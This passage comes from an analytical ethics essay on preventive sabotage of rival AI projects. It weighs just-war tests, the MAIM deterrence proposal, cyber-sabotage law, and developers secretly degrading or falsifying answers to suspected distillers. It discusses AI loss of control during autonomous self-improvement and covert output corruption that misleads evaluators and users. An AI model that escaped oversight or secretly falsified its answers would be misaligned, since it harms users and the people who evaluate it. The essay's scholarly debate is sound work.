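Pre-emptive action responds to an attack that is about to happen, while preventive action responds to a threat that may arise later. Lawyers usually draw the line with a test that grew out of a British raid in 1837. An American steamboat, the *Caroline*, was supplying rebels against British rule in Canada. British forces crossed the Niagara River into New York State at night and set the boat on fire, and at least one American died. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and also that the raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

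The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks this test is too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he allows a state to strike first if its enemy has clearly shown that it intends harm and is actively preparing to do it, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. His main example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. He doesn't allow a state to go to war merely because a neighbour is growing stronger, a justification European rulers often gave for their wars over the balance of power.

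Suppose US intelligence learns that a Chinese laboratory plans to let AI systems design their own successors and expects the work to take nine months. Webster's test rules out sabotage, because nine months leaves time to deliberate. Walzer's test comes closer to permitting it, since the laboratory is making active preparations and sabotage may be too late once the work is finished. But a government's desire for better AI for its economy and army doesn't show that it intends to attack. Unless that government has also threatened somebody, sabotage would be preventive by either standard.

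Some international lawyers prefer to ask whether a state is about to lose its last good chance to defend itself, rather than how soon an attack would come. This test suits AI better because the final step might be quick and irreversible. But the imminent loss of that chance shows only that waiting would be dangerous if an attack is coming. It isn't evidence of a coming attack, because every foreign project, including the harmless ones, eventually passes the point where outsiders could have stopped it.

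### Whether a state can be liable for a threat it has not yet posed

The philosopher Randall Dipert, in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (2006), argues that some preventive wars are probably justified. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A state may defend itself against an attack because the attack would do serious and wrongful harm.
2. An attack that comes next year can do as much harm as one that comes tomorrow.
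3. The main reason to care how close an attack is in time is that we can be surer of a close one.
4. So a state that was sure enough of a distant attack, and had no milder way to avert it, could justifiably strike first.

Whether sabotage is justified then depends on how certain a state must be, and Dipert makes a threshold of evidence part of the moral test. Governments have a poor record of judging when they have met such a threshold. In 2003, American and British leaders invaded Iraq after expressing great confidence that it had chemical and biological weapons, but the invaders found no stockpiles.

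David Rodin rejects the third step. In *The Problem with Prevention* (2007), he argues that people become liable to defensive harm through what they do, so someone who may attack later still has all their rights. On this view, an imminent attack differs from a distant one because the attacker has already begun to do wrong. Rodin also doubts that preventive war can be justified by its results, because they are too hard to foresee and because letting every state attack whenever it feared the future would give them all more to fear.

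Dipert's side can compare preventive sabotage to arrests for conspiracy, since police may arrest people who are planning a murder even if it is a month away. But the plotters have already done something wrong by agreeing to kill, and the police must answer to a court. The comparison supports action against leaders who have decided to attack, but not against leaders who might decide to if they ever had the means.

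AI complicates this argument because people fear two different harms from a foreign project. The first is that the owner will use a powerful system to dominate other countries. Rodin's objection applies fully to this fear, because the harm requires a further decision that the owner's leaders may never make. The second is that the owner will lose control of the system, which could harm other countries without anyone deciding to attack them. A government that approves a training run with a real chance of escaping its control is already exposing foreigners to that risk. On McMahan's account it would be liable, much like the driver who chose to take a car onto the road.

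The case for preventive sabotage is stronger when the feared harm is loss of control. But the saboteur will often be running the same kind of project at home. Someone racing another driver through a town can't justify shooting out the other car's tyres and then carrying on at the same speed. If a state sabotages a foreign project because nobody could control the result, it should already have stopped its own project, or at least offered to.

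Sabotage also differs from the wars that Dipert and Rodin discuss in that it need not kill anyone. A worm that ruins only a training run destroys months of its owner's work. But a missile that hits a data centre at night may kill technicians and guards who have no say over what the machines compute and who bear little or no liability.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Their argument runs as follows:

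1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals and perhaps disable their nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. The major powers understand this, or soon will, and are watching one another's progress.
3. They would rather risk a conflict than let a rival dominate them.
4. They are able to sabotage a large AI project.
5. So they will threaten to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance, and carry out the threat if necessary.
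6. Expecting this, states will hold back from such bids.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the fourth premise. They argue that the most advanced projects need data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on research.

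*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI systems with little human oversight. The paper argues that this is the most likely route to AI dominance, and that it could also end in a loss of control.

A state that objects to a rival's project would start with spying and covert interference, and could then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres or their power supply. The milder steps would show that it objects and is ready to go further. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, discuss where the red lines are and let inspectors check what large data centres are doing. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, notes that their proposal also includes building data centres in rural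 areas, so that an attack on one would not kill civilians in a city.

MAIM also requires each state to leave its own projects open to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972 when they agreed to limit their missile defences, so neither could hope to strike first and escape retaliation.

### Why a rival's lead might not matter

The first premise matters ethically as well as strategically, because it determines how much harm the sabotage could avert. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, give several reasons to doubt the premise. AI may improve without a sudden jump, so no country would get far ahead. A rival could steal the leader's model. States could also protect their nuclear forces well enough to deter an opponent with much better AI. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*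 (2025), also question whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming if AI systems took over the research, since they might make years of progress in that time. A government would be foolish to ignore this possibility, but nobody has observed such a process. A state that sabotages a project to prevent domination is relying on a prediction that it would occur and a guess about what its rival would do with the power.

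### A prediction or a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the situation the AI powers are already in. It aims to make this deterrence more stable and does not call for anyone to attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, accordingly treats the argument as a forecast of what great powers will do. In their joint article, though, Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear whether the paper predicts this behaviour or endorses it.

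A reader who defended MAIM in that article's comments conceded the point and separated the two claims. The descriptive claim is that states can cripple one another's AI projects and will have strong reasons to do so. The normative claim is that they should preserve this mutual vulnerability as technology changes, for instance by agreeing to keep their computing power centralised and visible.

Neither claim implies that any particular act of sabotage would be right. We can predict that hungry people will steal without approving of each theft, and we can want two enemies to remain vulnerable without wanting either to attack. But Hendrycks and Khoja also make a moral judgment, which needs a moral argument. They write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were autonomously designing the next generation.

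Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is already coercive, so sabotaging it is self-defence. They are answering Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The reply works if the rival really is seeking dominance, but it is much weaker if the rival is only trying to build better AI, perhaps because it fears falling behind. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies plan to automate their research. By their standard, China could soon have as good a case for sabotaging American companies as the United States has for sabotaging Chinese ones.

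### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

A defender of MAIM might grant that sabotage would be wrong and still want states to threaten it. Philosophers debated a similar question during the Cold War. If the Soviet Union had launched its missiles, an American counterstrike on Soviet cities would have killed millions of innocent people and saved few or none, yet the threat may have prevented war. Many people believe it is wrong to intend a wrongful act, even conditionally. Gregory Kavka, in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), argued that deterrence can be an exception, because the intention has good effects that don't depend on anyone carrying it out.

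A threat of sabotage is easier to defend than a nuclear threat in one respect, because sabotage can still stop the project if deterrence fails, whereas nuclear retaliation would not save the people already killed. But officials are much more likely to carry out a threat of sabotage, because they will be less afraid to order a cyberattack than a nuclear war. Whether the threat is justified therefore depends heavily on how likely it is to deter.

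Let *d* be that chance, *B* the benefit if the threat works, and *L* the net harm of carrying it out if it doesn't. A state that means what it says should expect its threat to do more good than harm only if

*d·B* > (1 − *d*)·*L*, or *d* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

If carrying out the threat would do nine times as much harm as successful deterrence does good, the threat has to work more than 90% of the time to do more good than harm on average. Nobody can guarantee that when the two sides may understand the red line differently.

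A government could threaten sabotage without intending to carry it out. But a convincing threat needs prepared malware, perhaps already hidden in the rival's network, and officers who are ready to use it. An officer may act on a false report, and a rival that discovers the malware can't tell that its owner was bluffing. Threatening a brief and reversible interruption avoids most of these problems, since much less depends on the threat working. Threatening a missile strike that would be wrong to carry out seems very hard to justify.

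### Whether rivals can see the danger in time

Much of the debate compares MAIM with Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The table lists the main differences that Wildeford and Delaney identify, with replies from Hendrycks and Khoja and from the defender in the comments.

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | Doubts about AI sabotage | Replies |
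|---|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Launching a missile | AI improves in small steps, none of them obviously the one to punish | Fully automated AI research can serve as the line |
| Warning | States can usually see missiles coming | Rivals may hide a project, or others may misjudge it | Large data centres are visible for now, and inspections could help later |
| Knowing who attacked | Usually clear | Attackers may be impossible to trace | The risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it |
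| Attacks that work | Very likely to succeed | The owner can rebuild or move the project | Guarding against attack still costs the owner time and money |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know what a launch would bring | Few officials think about AI training this way | They will as the stakes become clearer |

The lack of warning is probably the most serious of these problems for the ethics of sabotage, because it determines how often a state would attack a harmless project. Arnold gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, which the United States mistakes for a rush towards superintelligence. Chips and data centres are also poor measures of progress, because progress also comes from better algorithms, which satellites can't see. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had cost considerably less to develop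 than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. Senior US policymakers said it had surprised them.

A government could just as easily miss a real breakthrough, and fear of doing so makes false alarms more likely. Arnold describes a government that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough. It can wait for better evidence and risk permanent domination, or attack and risk retaliation. Its rival knows this and may attack first, so each side has a reason to strike early even if both would prefer that nobody did. Spying adds to the pressure because agents inside a laboratory to measure its progress can also steal its work.

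David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years, which leaves time to notice it and respond. If they are right, sabotage becomes more feasible but harder to call pre-emptive, because a state with a year of warning also has a year for inspections and negotiations, and has to explain why it didn't try those. If Abecassis is right, the threat may be imminent in Webster's sense, but perhaps nobody will find out in time.

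They also argue that red lines can be vague. The United States has never specified how large a cyberattack on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has brought down its power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably". This is fairly persuasive as strategy. But an attacker knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas a laboratory may not know whether its next experiment crosses a line. A court is also independent of both parties, while under MAIM the state that feels threatened decides what is reasonable. A developer that had no fair warning hasn't shown bad faith by continuing, so its conduct does little to make it liable.

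### Whether sabotage only causes delay

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Stuxnet, the best-known case of sabotage against a state's technology programme, supports their doubt about sabotage. This worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, attacked centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium at Natanz. It changed their speed until they failed, while showing the operators normal readings. News reports have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it.

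Stuxnet seems to have destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, according to an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security. Iran replaced them within months and continued to enrich uranium. The worm also spread beyond Natanz, and the security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, around 40% of them outside Iran. It did little damage to most of these because it was designed to act only on machines set up like those at Natanz. A worm with cruder targeting could have broken factories in countries that had no part in the dispute.

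*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects, partly because attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do. It examines how AI agents might change this, so the past may be a poor guide. But if attackers become more capable, the countries that own advanced AI will also be the best equipped to strike back.

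Bombing a project can make the state behind it more determined to pursue it. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Some historians think it led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret weapons programme. An AI developer could respond to sabotage in the same way, by hiding its computers and cutting back on safety work to recover lost time. This would make the project more dangerous and prevent the attacker from monitoring it.

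Even a temporary setback can be worth causing if governments use the time, for instance to agree on inspections.

Rehman and his RAND colleagues raise a related problem for deterrence. A state that gives up its project loses it for certain, while a state that continues loses it only if the sabotage succeeds. So if the rival stands to lose only the project, the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still steer the rival towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. They don't think a state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences once it expected a strong response. They may be right about cautious leaders, but others will see a threat of sabotage as a reason to hurry.

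### Retaliation by a nuclear power

The most dangerous step is the response to the sabotage, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear policy review, which suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. If Chinese leaders believed this, they might accept a high risk of American domination rather than attack a US data centre, and the threat behind MAIM would not be credible. If they didn't believe it, they might attack and start a war by mistake.

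Wildeford and Delaney also wrote that the world regards training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Iran's drones have since hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf, and Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, reports that Iran then listed dozens more targets run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies. The strikes weaken the claim that no state would dare to bomb a data centre. They give less support to MAIM, because Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun. Nobody has tested how a nuclear power would respond to such an attack in peacetime.

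Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that without red lines or inspections, frightened states might still attack one another, and with less warning. They are right that rejecting MAIM may not bring peace. But under MAIM, officials would learn to treat a training run as a possible act of war, which could make attacks easier to order. It isn't obvious whether this effect would be larger than the benefit of red lines and inspections.

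Another RAND study, *Striking First* (2006), by Karl Mueller and colleagues, offers a general framework for decisions about preventive and pre-emptive attack, based on how certain the threat is and how much better the attacker would do by striking first than by waiting and defending itself. For AI, the threat is uncertain, but the advantage of striking first could be enormous, at least for anyone who accepts the first premise of MAIM. People who read the same intelligence can therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on which factor they give more weight.

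A state can also reduce the advantage of striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. The idea comes from Cold War developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Submarines are the familiar example, since a country whose submarines can survive a first strike doesn't have to launch its missiles at the first alarm.

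Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable. If a rival hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate or open them to inspection, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat this as confirming its belligerent intentions. After the strikes in the Gulf, however, any sensible company would want stronger protection. Hardening is therefore weak evidence of aggression, and on its own it can't make a state liable to attack. Resilience also has the moral advantage of threatening nobody directly, but it does nothing to stop a state that is about to lose control of its own AI.

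Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour international cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja also want cooperation, but they doubt that wary states will accept inspections unless forced to. They disagree partly about whether threats lead rivals to negotiate or discourage them from it, and threats have had both effects in nuclear diplomacy.

### What the CNAS report recommends

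In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by former White House official Jacob Stokes that many people took as a call to bomb China. The report assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China.

The report's executive summary makes nine recommendations and doesn't mention sabotage or military strikes. The closest recommendation is to rehearse when and how American officials might act to keep China from building AGI. Others are to open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, to track progress with better technical measures, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

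Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a state that had fallen behind "could" try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems through physical infiltration or a cyberattack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents the same passage as advice about what the United States "should" do. The article quotes Stokes's warning that missiles and bombs would be "the most dangerous" option and carry the greatest risk of escalation, but its headline presents bombing as his advice to the government.

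Both articles also say the report treats AGI as inevitable, but the summary explicitly declines to judge whether or when AGI will arrive. It adds that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and that AGI is not yet the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. These findings count against a preventive strike because they cast doubt on the size of the threat and the rival's intentions. CNAS also warns that AGI may not arrive suddenly or observably, which raises Arnold's problem again.

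The press didn't invent the military option, however. At an online event in September, Stokes said that US defence and intelligence agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such extreme measures. This is reasonable, because officials who set a standard of evidence in peacetime are less likely to lower it in a panic, and an exercise may show them that every option leads to a war. But planning also gives Chinese officials a new reason to hide their data centres if they agree with *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and expressed concern that the ideas could become official policy.

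TechRadar asks whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. Anyone who defends a preventive strike has to answer that question. Saying that democracies can be trusted with powerful AI is unlikely to persuade people who live outside them, and it doesn't address the danger of losing control of the AI.

Stealing the technology would be a milder response than sabotage. Theft isn't an intervention as defined here, because the owner keeps its system. The commenter who defends MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article still calls it a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the rival's lead. Theft addresses the fear of domination fairly well. If the danger is instead that nobody can control the system, theft makes things worse, because two states then have it.

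### The international law of cyber sabotage

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. A missile strike on a data centre is plainly a use of force. Most governments and lawyers judge cyber operations by their scale and effects. Malware that makes machines destroy themselves probably counts as force, but the status of malware that deletes files or slows a training run is disputed. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyberwarfare, classes Stuxnet as a use of force but records disagreement among its experts about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to respond with force.

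A state that sabotages an AI project can't easily claim self-defence, because building powerful technology isn't an armed attack. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that international law doesn't limit a state's armaments unless the state has accepted the limit. Current law doesn't support treating a bid for AI dominance as an act of war, but Hendrycks and Khoja write that others could consider it one, and they expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes.

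Sabotage that doesn't amount to a use of force can still be illegal. International law prohibits a state from coercing another over matters that state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic policy. It is unclear whether secret sabotage counts as coercion, since a government that thinks its computers are faulty isn't under pressure to change its policy. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), however, the attacker wants its rival to recognise the sabotage as a warning. This openness would make the sabotage more stabilising, but it also makes it easier to classify as prohibited intervention.

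States also disagree about sovereignty. France holds that a cyber operation that causes effects on its territory can violate its sovereignty even without force or coercion. Britain has said that international law contains no separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations. If a British agency secretly corrupted data on a French server, France might therefore consider the operation illegal even if Britain did not.

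When a state breaks international law, the victim state may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make the offender comply. They must be proportionate, should be reversible where possible and may not involve force. The victim usually has to ask the offender to stop first. Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, two former US military lawyers, argue in *The Use of Force and Cyber Countermeasures* (2018) that these traditional limits suit cyber operations badly, because an attack can do its damage before the victim has completed the required steps. Even under looser rules, a state would have trouble justifying preventive sabotage as a countermeasure, because countermeasures must respond to a wrongful act and no treaty forbids a state to train a powerful model.

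The remaining defence is necessity, which doesn't require the target to have done anything wrong. A state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. But it may not seriously damage another state's essential interests, and it can't rely on necessity if it helped to create the peril. Necessity also doesn't excuse aggression. In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. This test is close to Dipert's view of prevention, and it sets a standard of proof that no current forecast about AI could meet. A state that is itself racing towards superintelligence may also have helped to create the peril.

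### Whether a lawful operation can be wrong

The moral requirements of necessity and proportionality apply to mild acts as well as to armed attacks. Suppose a government that shares Britain's view of sovereignty secretly slows a foreign training run by altering some of its data. Its lawyers approve the operation because it breaks nothing and pressures nobody. On their reading, it violates no rule and so needs no justification, which means they don't have to ask whether the project was dangerous. If the project was developing a cancer test, the government has wasted the researchers' work and perhaps delayed treatment for patients. It has also wronged them, because it had no adequate evidence of a threat.

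Legality matters to some extent, because laws that every state knows in advance make behaviour more predictable, and a state that breaks them weakens a protection it relies on itself. But the law on cyber sabotage is so unsettled that a government can often find a respectable lawyer to approve what it already wants to do. It should worry more if it can't explain to the patients, even years later, what evidence it had.

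## Refusing service to a rival and corrupting what it copies

If a rival is training its model on the answers a developer's model gives, the developer can spoil the training run by changing those answers, without breaking into the rival's network. It can also close the rival's accounts or announce that it will serve the rival a weaker model. These measures look much milder than sabotage between states because the developer acts only on its own product, but secretly giving false answers can hurt people who have never dealt with either company.

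### What a copy keeps and what it loses

To distil a strong model, a copier asks it many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The copy improves if it is also trained on the reasoning behind each answer, so copiers ask the strong model to write out its thinking step by step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes copiers who ask a model to grade other models' work and explain each grade, which reveals how it judges quality.

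The safety argument against unauthorised copying runs as follows:

1. The original model has dangerous abilities, and its developer has added safeguards that limit their use.
2. A rival that trains on the model's answers acquires some of these abilities.
3. The rival doesn't acquire the safeguards and may not build its own.
4. Some people will use the copy to do harm that the original would have refused to help with.
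5. So a developer that prevents the copying prevents some of that harm.

Anthropic makes this argument in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and adds that the danger grows if the copier publishes its model for anyone to download.

The second premise is only partly convincing, because safeguards also keep dangerous answers from copiers. A copier that asks how to make a bioweapon and is refused learns nothing about making one. The copiers in Anthropic's account mostly wanted coding, tool use and reasoning. Most uses of these abilities are harmless, but a model that writes better software can also write better attacks, so the argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

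On the third premise, Anthropic claims only that copies are "unlikely" to keep the safeguards. A copier can train its own model to refuse requests. Anthropic itself reports that DeepSeek used Claude to write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, apparently to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. Outsiders can test the model a copier releases to see whether it took as much care over weapons. Officials also sometimes mean safeguards whose loss would not help anyone build a weapon. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in April that copying can remove guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

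### The campaigns that developers disclosed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers had got access through resellers.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe replies |
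| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still copying. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Two other American developers made similar disclosures that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to reproduce the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English.

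The US government made broader accusations on September 8. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. They said that copying was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. China rejected the claims the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai had already criticised US policy on distillation, attributing it to unease about China's progress, especially with open-source models.

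Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but outsiders can't check its logs. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. They may mean later updates of DeepSeek's models. Since three competing developers reported similar campaigns, large-scale copying seems likely, but it is far less certain how much it contributed to any Chinese model.

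### Closing accounts, open limits and secret limits

Closing an account is the simplest response, but copiers can open another. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost.

A developer can instead give weaker answers openly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with visible safeguards against distillation. If the agencies are right that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model, these safeguards didn't stop all copying. An open limit lets a copier keep rephrasing a request until the notice disappears.

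Anthropic also planned secret limits for Fable 5 that were not aimed at distillation. The model would give less effective help with building frontier models, such as designing the systems that train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original policy, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were furious. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it supported the view that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes openly switching to an older Opus model instead.

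Developers have said less about secretly altering answers for copiers. In February Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make its outputs less useful for illicit distillation. Google has described real-time defences intended to make a copy perform worse, according to TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*. Google said that during the campaign against Gemini it had protected the model's internal reasoning, which means withholding it rather than falsifying it. In these statements, neither company confirms that it gave copiers false answers.

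The US agencies were more direct and advised developers to "subtly alter responses". Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists milder options for suspected copiers, such as shallower reasoning, an inconsistent style or an unannounced switch to a weaker model. None of these requires the developer to state anything false. The agencies suggest altering responses without notice once a developer has confirmed the copying. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) likewise says this advice is for high-confidence cases. But in their summary, the agencies recommend it for "suspected" attempts, so a developer that reads only the summary could act on much weaker evidence.

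The agencies also want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. An evaluator who unknowingly tests a weakened model will publish wrong results. Even Fable 5's open limits caused difficulties for evaluators. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch to the weaker model in a separate log, which evaluators had to search to find out which model had answered.

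### Whether altered answers protect a model

*The Distillation Game*, by Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, treats distillation as a contest in which the developer alters its answers while keeping them useful, and the copier concentrates on the most valuable ones. But answers that help users more can also be easier to imitate. The proposed defence suppresses the outputs that would help a copier most. It works best if the developer can tell copiers from customers, but a single request from a copier can look ordinary. Anthropic recognises copying mainly from patterns across many accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt.

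The US agencies report that the Chinese companies have sophisticated methods for detecting altered answers and switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks them. A copier that checks carefully will throw away obvious errors and keep the subtle ones, which its customers are also least likely to notice. So the false answers that work best against the copier are the most dangerous to everyone who later uses the copy.

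### The case for corrupting a copy

A developer could defend secretly corrupted answers like this:

1. The copier used false identities to get something that the developer had refused to sell it.
2. Someone who obtains answers by fraud has no right to true ones.
3. The copier can avoid all the harm by stopping.
4. Closing accounts and limiting answers openly have not stopped the copying.
5. So the developer may give the copier answers that will make the copy work badly.

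Critics of the first premise accuse developers of hypocrisy. mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, complains that Anthropic trained its models on the open internet and then treated people like thieves for copying its outputs. Anthropic says that its crawler follows websites' instructions about what it may collect and doesn't open pages that require a login. Reading a public page is different from opening thousands of false accounts after a ban. But many writers never agreed to have models trained on their work, so a complaint about copying without permission sounds awkward coming from an AI developer. The safety argument doesn't depend on that complaint.

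The second premise is plausible, since a homeowner is surely allowed to lie to a burglar about where the jewellery is. But copiers, unlike burglars, often pay. The agencies describe copiers who buy premium subscriptions in bulk, and a developer that knowingly charges them full price for bad answers is cheating too. It should close the account or return the money.

A milder kind of deception might serve some of the same purposes. Mapmakers have occasionally drawn streets that don't exist so they can tell when a competitor has copied their map. A developer could plant harmless quirks in its answers to a suspected copier and later look for them in the rival's model. This would not stop the copying, but it could give a court or regulator useful evidence without making the copy any worse.

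### Honest customers and people who rely on the copy

Even an accurate detector will flag many honest customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 that belong to copiers. Its detector flags 99% of the copiers and one in a thousand honest accounts, or about 23,800 copiers and 10,000 honest customers. If every flagged account gets false answers, roughly 30% of the accounts that get them belong to honest customers.

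Resellers make a company more likely to mistake ordinary users for copiers because, as Anthropic notes, they mix copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. A student in Shanghai who buys access from a reseller may be breaking Anthropic's regional rules, but isn't training a rival model. A false answer, unlike a closed account, gives the student no reason to complain or look for another tool.

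The people who later rely on the copy have an even stronger objection. Imagine an engineer in Kenya who downloads a free Chinese model to help write software for a pumping station. The model has learned a subtle programming error from corrupted answers, and the pumps fail. The engineer did nothing to create the threat and isn't liable to defensive harm. Because the model can be downloaded freely, the developer doesn't know whom to warn.

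The developer can reply that the copier chose to distribute a model built on data it had no right to, and the copier certainly shares the blame for the engineer's loss. But the developer is also responsible, because it planted the error hoping the copier would miss it. If the developer also expects bad experiences to drive customers away from the copy, it is using harm to those customers as a means, and McMahan's stricter standard applies.

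This objection applies much less to answers that are only weak. A copy trained on shallow answers will be less capable, but its users can discover this from ordinary tests, and they only miss out on an improvement. If the answers are false, the copy may pass the same tests and fail later, when somebody depends on it. A developer that corrupts a copy for the sake of safety may therefore make it less predictable.

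### The rule against spring guns

A spring gun is a firearm rigged to shoot whoever opens a door or trips a wire. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple had put one in the bedroom of an empty farmhouse after repeated break-ins. It badly wounded Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars. The Iowa Supreme Court still upheld a $30,000 award to him, because owners may not set a trap that uses deadly force they could not justify using in person.

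The court reasoned mainly that human life matters more than property. A copier that trains on corrupted answers loses money and months of work but suffers no physical injury. Owners may generally defend their property by means that do no serious injury, such as a fence with visible spikes. The comparison is therefore too harsh on the developer if we consider only the harm to the copier.

A spring gun also fires at anyone who triggers it, whatever their reason for being there. In *Bird v. Holbrook* (1828), an English landowner had set one in the walled garden where he grew tulips, and it shot a young man who had climbed in to fetch a neighbour's stray peahen. Software that automatically corrupts answers can likewise target the wrong person, although a developer can reduce this risk by having people review each case first.

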